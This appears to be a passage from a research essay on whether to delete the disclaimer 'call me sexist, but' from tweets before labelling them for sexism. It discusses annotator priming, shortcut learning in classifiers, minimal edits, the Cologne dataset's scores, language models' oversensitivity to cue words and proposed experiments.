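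Cercas Curry and colleagues give this view some theoretical support. They argue that a statement is sexist if it contains a stereotype that a culture recognises, whereas offence is a reaction that varies from reader to reader. They recommend labelling sexism and offence separately. On this account, a phrase that offends workers without adding a stereotype shouldn't change the sexism label.

But their argument doesn't always favour deletion. It rules out labelling by offence, but it still allows workers to read the whole sentence. They say the correct label depends on the culture and period in which someone makes the statement, and a worker has to understand the statement before looking for a stereotype in it. If the luggage tweet conveys a stereotype only with its opening, a worker who never sees the opening can't find the stereotype.

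The other view is that a label should describe the whole utterance, as readers encounter it. Twitter users saw the tweets with "call me sexist, but" intact, and could use the phrase to judge what the speaker meant, as people ordinarily do with language. A label that ignores the phrase describes an edited version of what the speaker wrote.

*Detecting Sarcasm in Multimodal Social Platforms* (2016) shows how much readers can miss when they see only part of a post. Annotators judged posts whose writers had meant them sarcastically. They recognised the sarcasm in 38% of the Instagram posts from the text alone, and the total rose to 75% after they saw the images for the rest. The total could not have fallen, since no one seems to have rechecked the posts already called sarcastic, but the increase is too large to be mainly an artefact of that. An image usually adds more information than a stock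 phrase, so the loss from deleting a disclaimer should be smaller.

The weakness of the whole-utterance view is that it does not separate priming from understanding. If workers label "Call me sexist, but I had soup for lunch" as sexist, Y(1) includes their mistake. Supporters could reply that real readers make the same mistake. That is a good answer if the label is meant to predict readers' reactions, but not if it is meant to record what the speaker said.

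### Which label suits which use

Moderators deal with posts as users see them, so a moderation dataset should normally use the whole utterance. Pandya and colleagues suggest that how a post looks to its recipient may be more useful to know than what the sender intended. They also contrast a livestream where no sexism is tolerated with a large platform whose moderators want to be sure most users would object. Moderators in both settings would want labels for the full text, but those on the livestream might act if only one worker in five objected.

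A social scientist who counts sexist opinions over time has more reason to have the opinion labelled without the phrase. "Call me sexist, but" was partly a meme, and memes change in popularity. If the phrase raises the number of "sexist" labels, a year in which it was popular would look more sexist than a year in which people expressed the same opinions without it. Deleting the phrase removes that distortion, but only if the researcher also finds tweets by a method that doesn't depend on it.

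Researchers studying what speakers believe need the whole utterance, because the cue phrase shows that the speaker knew how the remark would sound. In comparisons between datasets, consistency matters more than which view researchers choose, so they need to delete comparable cues from every source or from none. Anyone studying disclaimers themselves needs the labels given both with and without the phrase.

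The Cologne team wanted to measure sexist opinions and attitudes, so Y(0) was a reasonable choice for most of the tweets in its dataset. Its codebook defines "not sexist" content as "not a direct statement of sexist opinion", which also favours remarks that can stand alone. The documentation would be more accurate with a note that the labels describe the text without the phrase and may miss sexism that the phrase helped to convey.

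Researchers who want the speaker's meaning without the priming could split the job between two groups of workers. One worker reads the full tweet and restates the claim in plain words, without the disclaimer. For the luggage tweet, this might be "Women shouldn't have to carry heavy bags when a man is there." Five others then label the claim without seeing the tweet. At 20 cents for each restatement and six cents for each label, 1,280 tweets would cost $640.

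The first worker still sees the phrase, and may read more sexism into the tweet than it contains. Researchers could measure this by having other workers restate the stripped tweets, then comparing the two sets of claims. Where the claims match but Y(1) and Y(0) differ, the phrase has probably changed the label without changing what workers think the speaker said. Where the claims differ, someone who knows the codebook can read both and decide whether the phrase clarified the tweet or misled the worker.

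## What classifiers learn from text with the cue removed

Deleting "call me sexist, but" changes what a classifier can learn, even if every label stays the same. A classifier learns whatever features separate the sexist tweets from the others, and these can include a phrase that appears mostly in sexist tweets. This is called shortcut learning, in which the model relies on a feature that predicts the label in the training set but isn't what the label is about. The model fails when that feature no longer predicts the label.

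If a training set comes entirely from a search for the phrase, the phrase can't be a shortcut, because sexist and non-sexist tweets all contain it. The trouble starts when researchers mix these tweets with others. In the Cologne data, 773 of the 1,280 tweets from the phrase search were sexist (odds of 1.52 to 1), compared with 469 of the 2,034 relabelled tweets from the older sets (odds of 0.30 to 1). Suppose the team had left the phrase in, the labels had stayed the same, and no older tweet had contained it. A logistic regression that looked only for the phrase would give it a weight of

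ln(1.52 / 0.30) ≈ 1.6

Adding the phrase multiplies the odds of a "sexist" label by about five. If the rest of the luggage tweet gave it a one-in-three chance of getting that label, the phrase would raise the chance to 72%.

Taking equal numbers of sexist and non-sexist tweets from each source would remove this link. Deleting the phrase also removes the link, but it leaves the model with no labelled examples of a phrase that appears in real posts.

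| | Used on posts with the phrase | Used on posts without it |
|---|---|---|
| **Trained with the phrase** | Training and use match, but the model may flag jokes and critics who quote the phrase | The model may miss sexist posts, because the phrase it relied on is absent |
| **Trained on stripped text** | The model's response depends on what it learned about these words elsewhere | Training and use match, and the model has to judge the remark |

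Researchers usually set aside part of a dataset for testing, so they measure only the two combinations in which the training and test text both keep the cue phrase or both have it removed. A model that depends on the phrase can do well on such a test and still fail on a platform where few sexist posts contain it.

"Elsewhere" in the table can mean the rest of the training set. A simple word-counting model ignores words that were absent from its training data, but "sexist" would have appeared often in the Cologne data because many of the older tweets contained disclaimers.

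### Disclaimers in the older tweets

Samory and colleagues trained a logistic regression on the older tweets alone. It gives each word a coefficient, which is positive if the word makes a sexist label more likely. "Sexist" had the highest (3.83), followed by "girl" (2.94) and "rt" (2.89), the abbreviation for a retweet. When minimal edits made up half of the non-sexist training examples, the coefficient for "sexist" rose to 4.57. Both models multiply each coefficient by a score for how prominent the word is in the tweet. With a score of 0.3, "sexist" would multiply the odds of a sexist label by about three in the first model and four in the second.

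*Hateful Symbols or Hateful People?* (Waseem and Hovy, 2016) lists the 17 search terms used to collect the hostile tweets. They include "feminazi" and "notallmen" but not "sexist". Yet once Waseem and Hovy had removed common words such as "the", "sexist" was the second most frequent word in the tweets they labelled sexist, after "not". "Call" and "#notsexist" were also in the top ten.

The word order suggests that these words came from disclaimers, though people accusing others of sexism could have used them too. In *Online Hate Speech against Women*, Frenda, Ghanem and colleagues (2019) examined 2,503 of the same sexist tweets and listed frequent three-word sequences, including "Not sexist but", "call me sexist" and "sexist but women". One tweet they quote starts "Call me sexist, but I hate female receptionists", so the older data contains the exact phrase that the Cologne team later searched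 for.

Many of the disclaimers probably came from a single Twitter account. Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019), in *Detection of Abusive Language*, found that an account called "Yes You're Sexist" had supplied 1,320 of the sexist tweets. According to HuffPost UK's *'Yes, You're Sexist' Twitter Account Kicks Misogyny In The Balls*, an account of that name retweeted people who started a sentence with "I'm not sexist but" or something similar, to shame them. Waseem and Hovy had noted a few prolific users in their first searches, so they seem to have picked up disclaimers that someone else had already collected. The retweets would also explain the high coefficient for "rt".

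Disclaimers are therefore very likely the main reason for the coefficient of 3.83, although no one seems to have refitted the model without them. The Cologne workers would have seen most of the disclaimers when relabelling these tweets, so priming may also have raised the coefficient.

"Rt" dropped out of the five strongest predictors when the team added minimal edits, while the coefficient for "sexist" rose. A worker editing a retweet to make it non-sexist can leave "RT" in, but has good reason to delete "I'm not sexist but", since a harmless remark doesn't need it. If many workers deleted it, the edits strengthened the classifier's reliance on "sexist". Anyone could check this in the published pairs of original and edited tweets.

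So a model trained on all the sources still learned that "sexist" predicts the label, even though the phrase had been deleted from one source. It would probably rate "Call me sexist, but I had soup for lunch" as more sexist than the same tweet without the phrase.

### What the 2021 scores measured

The Cologne team scored its models with F1. The exact formula combines precision (the share of flagged texts that really are sexist) and recall (the share of sexist texts that the model flags):

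F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

They used macro F1, which calculates this once for the sexist class and once for the non-sexist class and averages the two.

A logistic regression trained on the older tweets had a macro F1 of around 90% on ordinary test tweets. Its score fell below 70% when minimal edits replaced all the non-sexist test tweets. Suppose a test set has 100 sexist and 100 non-sexist texts, and a model catches 90 of the sexist ones. Its macro F1 is 90% if it wrongly flags 10 of the non-sexist texts, and 69% if it wrongly flags 50. The logistic regression may therefore have flagged about half of the edits, which share most of their words with sexist tweets.

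The ordinary test was also easy. With the labels from earlier research, a rule that called a tweet sexist whenever it contained a gendered word scored 73%. The non-sexist tweets were mostly about other topics, so a model could do well by recognising the topic.

BERT, the strongest model the team tried, was trained on a mixture of all the sources. It scored 0.63 on the items from psychological questionnaires when the training data included minimal edits, and 0.60 when it didn't. Even models trained on other items from the same questionnaires scored no higher than 0.72.

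These results are outdated as a measure of what models can do, and they don't measure the effect of removing the cue. The team trained and tested only on stripped versions of the tweets from the phrase search, so no two of its scores differ only in whether the phrase was present. The drop in performance on minimal edits makes it plausible that a model would rely on the phrase if it were present, but it doesn't show whether deleting the phrase made the team's classifiers better or worse.

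Wiegand and colleagues deleted words from Waseem and Hovy's data before training and testing a classifier. Without the 17 search terms, its F1 fell from 80.5 to 76.3 (out of 100). Without 25 topic words such as "football" and "commentator", which had nothing to do with abuse but often appeared in abusive tweets, it fell to 74.7.

A classifier may score lower after deletion because the deleted words helped only on that dataset. Wiegand and colleagues also ran the original classifier on 500 new tweets that mentioned football or sport. It flagged 70% of them as abusive, when at most 5% were. On five other datasets, its F1 was between 53 and 62. Deleting "call me sexist, but" from a mixed dataset will probably also lower the score on that dataset, but the drop isn't evidence that deletion was a mistake.

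### How minimal edits can create a new shortcut

Minimal edits are meant to make models rely less on shortcuts. In *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias*, Sen, Samory and colleagues (2022) tested whether these edits also make models too likely to flag text containing words like "women". They trained one BERT model on the original Cologne data and another on a mixture in which minimal edits made up a quarter of the examples. They then tested both models on texts that contained gendered words.

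| Test texts with gendered words | Training data | Macro F1 | Non-sexist texts flagged | Sexist texts missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets from EXIST, a sexism detection competition | Original | 0.57 | 16% | 64% |
| | With edits | 0.65 | 37% | 33% |
| Sentences about women from HateCheck, a test suite | Original | 0.49 | 32% | 57% |
| | With edits | 0.53 | 49% | 41% |
| Cologne data | Original | 0.81 | 21% | 17% |
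| | With edits | 0.76 | 41% | 9% |

On the 2,224 EXIST tweets, the model trained with edits missed about 365 fewer sexist tweets but wrongly flagged about 220 more harmless ones. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm a wrong flag does. Sen and colleagues worry about wrong flags on posts by people who describe or protest against sexism, such as the critic who mocked men for saying "call me sexist, but".

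The edits probably had this effect because workers often made a tweet harmless by replacing the gendered word. Once the team added edits, "people" became the strongest sign of a non-sexist tweet in the 2021 logistic regression. Sen and colleagues also trained separate models on edits that changed gendered words and on edits that changed something else, such as inserting "not". On HateCheck, the BERT model trained on changes to gendered words wrongly flagged harmless sentences most often. Sen and colleagues recommend a mixture of edits.

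By the same reasoning, minimal edits might reduce a classifier's reliance on disclaimers. Researchers could show workers the full tweet and ask them to change only the remark after the disclaimer. An edit such as "Call me sexist, but women are usually as smart as men" reads oddly, but it gives the classifier a non-sexist example that contains the phrase.

### Where current models stand

Recent studies that reuse the Cologne tweets don't seem to have tested disclaimers. The German statements in *Exploring Gender Bias in Large Language Models* can't show how a model reacts to a disclaimer, because condensing the tweets removed the hedging. One tweet read "is it bad that I think girls playing football is just wrong?", and another included "Sorry" in a complaint about women boxing, but both became part of a flat statement that women should not do men's sports.

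Large language models can now detect sexism without training on labelled tweets. Even if a phrase is deleted from a training set, these models have almost certainly been trained on other text that contains it, including complaints about people who use it.

Bazaid and Zubiaga found that, on Arabic text, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and smaller models trained on labelled comments had fairly similar macro F1 scores but made opposite mistakes. GPT-5.6 Terra flagged too much talk about gender as sexist, such as religious advice on modest dress, and giving it the annotators' definition of sexism only reduced the problem. The smaller models missed implied sexism and rules about how women should behave. If models behave similarly in English, a large one might flag a harmless joke that opens with "call me sexist, but", while a small one might miss the luggage tweet.

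*Beyond Binary Classification* (2026) reports that larger models also beat smaller ones at detecting sexism in short videos, but that all of them were much worse at identifying the kind of sexism than at deciding whether a video was sexist. In *Demographic Biases and Gaps in the Perception of Sexism*, Tavarez-Rodríguez, Sánchez-Vega and López-Monroy (2025) report that language models matched people's overall opinion of sexism in tweets to some extent, but not the differences between age and gender groups.

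No one seems to have published a test of current models on disclaimers. The closest study, *"You" Is Not Toxic*, examined a much more ordinary cue, second-person words. Among news comments that crowd workers considered non-toxic, Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged 12% of those without the word "you" and 51% of those with four or more second-person words. A single crowd worker flagged 6% and 10%, respectively. Haiku labelled "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, but not the same sentence with "they" in place of "you". All seven language models in the study were oversensitive to second-person words.

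Haiku's labels falsely showed toxicity rising by 0.93 percentage points per level of reply, because replies deep in a thread address someone more often. The crowd's labels showed a slight fall. Rewriting "you" in the third person removed two thirds of the false rise, but showing Haiku the preceding comment made it larger.

The study also proves that high overall agreement with human labels can't rule out such a bias. A model could have a kappa of 0.9 and still show toxicity rising or falling steeply with depth, depending on where its few errors lie. A good overall score on a sexism dataset is equally uninformative about how a model handles disclaimers if only a few posts contain one. Testing the model with and without the phrase, as proposed earlier, would be more informative.

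### Training with and without the cue

For classifiers that learn from labelled tweets, the missing experiment has to vary the training data as well. With the two sets of labels proposed earlier for the 1,280 tweets, one from workers who saw the phrase and one from workers who didn't, researchers would train four models:

| Text the model sees in training | Text the workers saw | What the model represents |
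|---|---|---|
| Full | Full | An ordinary keyword-sampled dataset |
| Stripped | Stripped | The Cologne team's choice |
| Full | Stripped | A possible shortcut, without primed labels |
| Stripped | Full | Primed labels, without a visible shortcut |

Each model would classify both versions of tweets it hadn't seen in training, and researchers would score its predictions against both sets of labels. The last two models matter because comparing only the first two couldn't separate the phrase's effect on workers from its effect on the classifier.

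The phrase can become a shortcut only if the training data also include tweets from other sources. The older Cologne sets would work, but researchers training on stripped text would have to delete the disclaimers from those sets too. Otherwise the "stripped" models would learn about the word "sexist" from the retweets.

Training each model five times, holding back a different fifth of the tweets for testing each time, would give 1,280 test results per model. If two models classified 10% of the tweets differently, a gap in accuracy of more than about 1.7 percentage points would be unlikely to be due to chance. Training would take little computing time, since Sen and colleagues trained each of their BERT models for sexism in under four hours on a 40-core processor.

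The most direct test of a shortcut is to add the phrase to the start of harmless tweets that never had it and count how many the model newly flags. If the model trained on full tweets with labels from stripped ones flagged many more, and the model trained on stripped tweets with the same labels didn't, deletion would have prevented a shortcut. If both did, BERT probably learned the association in pretraining, and deleting the phrase wouldn't be enough.

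A fifth model could test an alternative to deletion, in which researchers add the phrase to a random half of the stripped tweets from each source, whatever their label. The phrase would then be common in the training data but wouldn't predict the label, which addresses both the shortcut and the mismatch with real posts. But the model would also learn to ignore the phrase in tweets that depend on it, like the one about the luggage.
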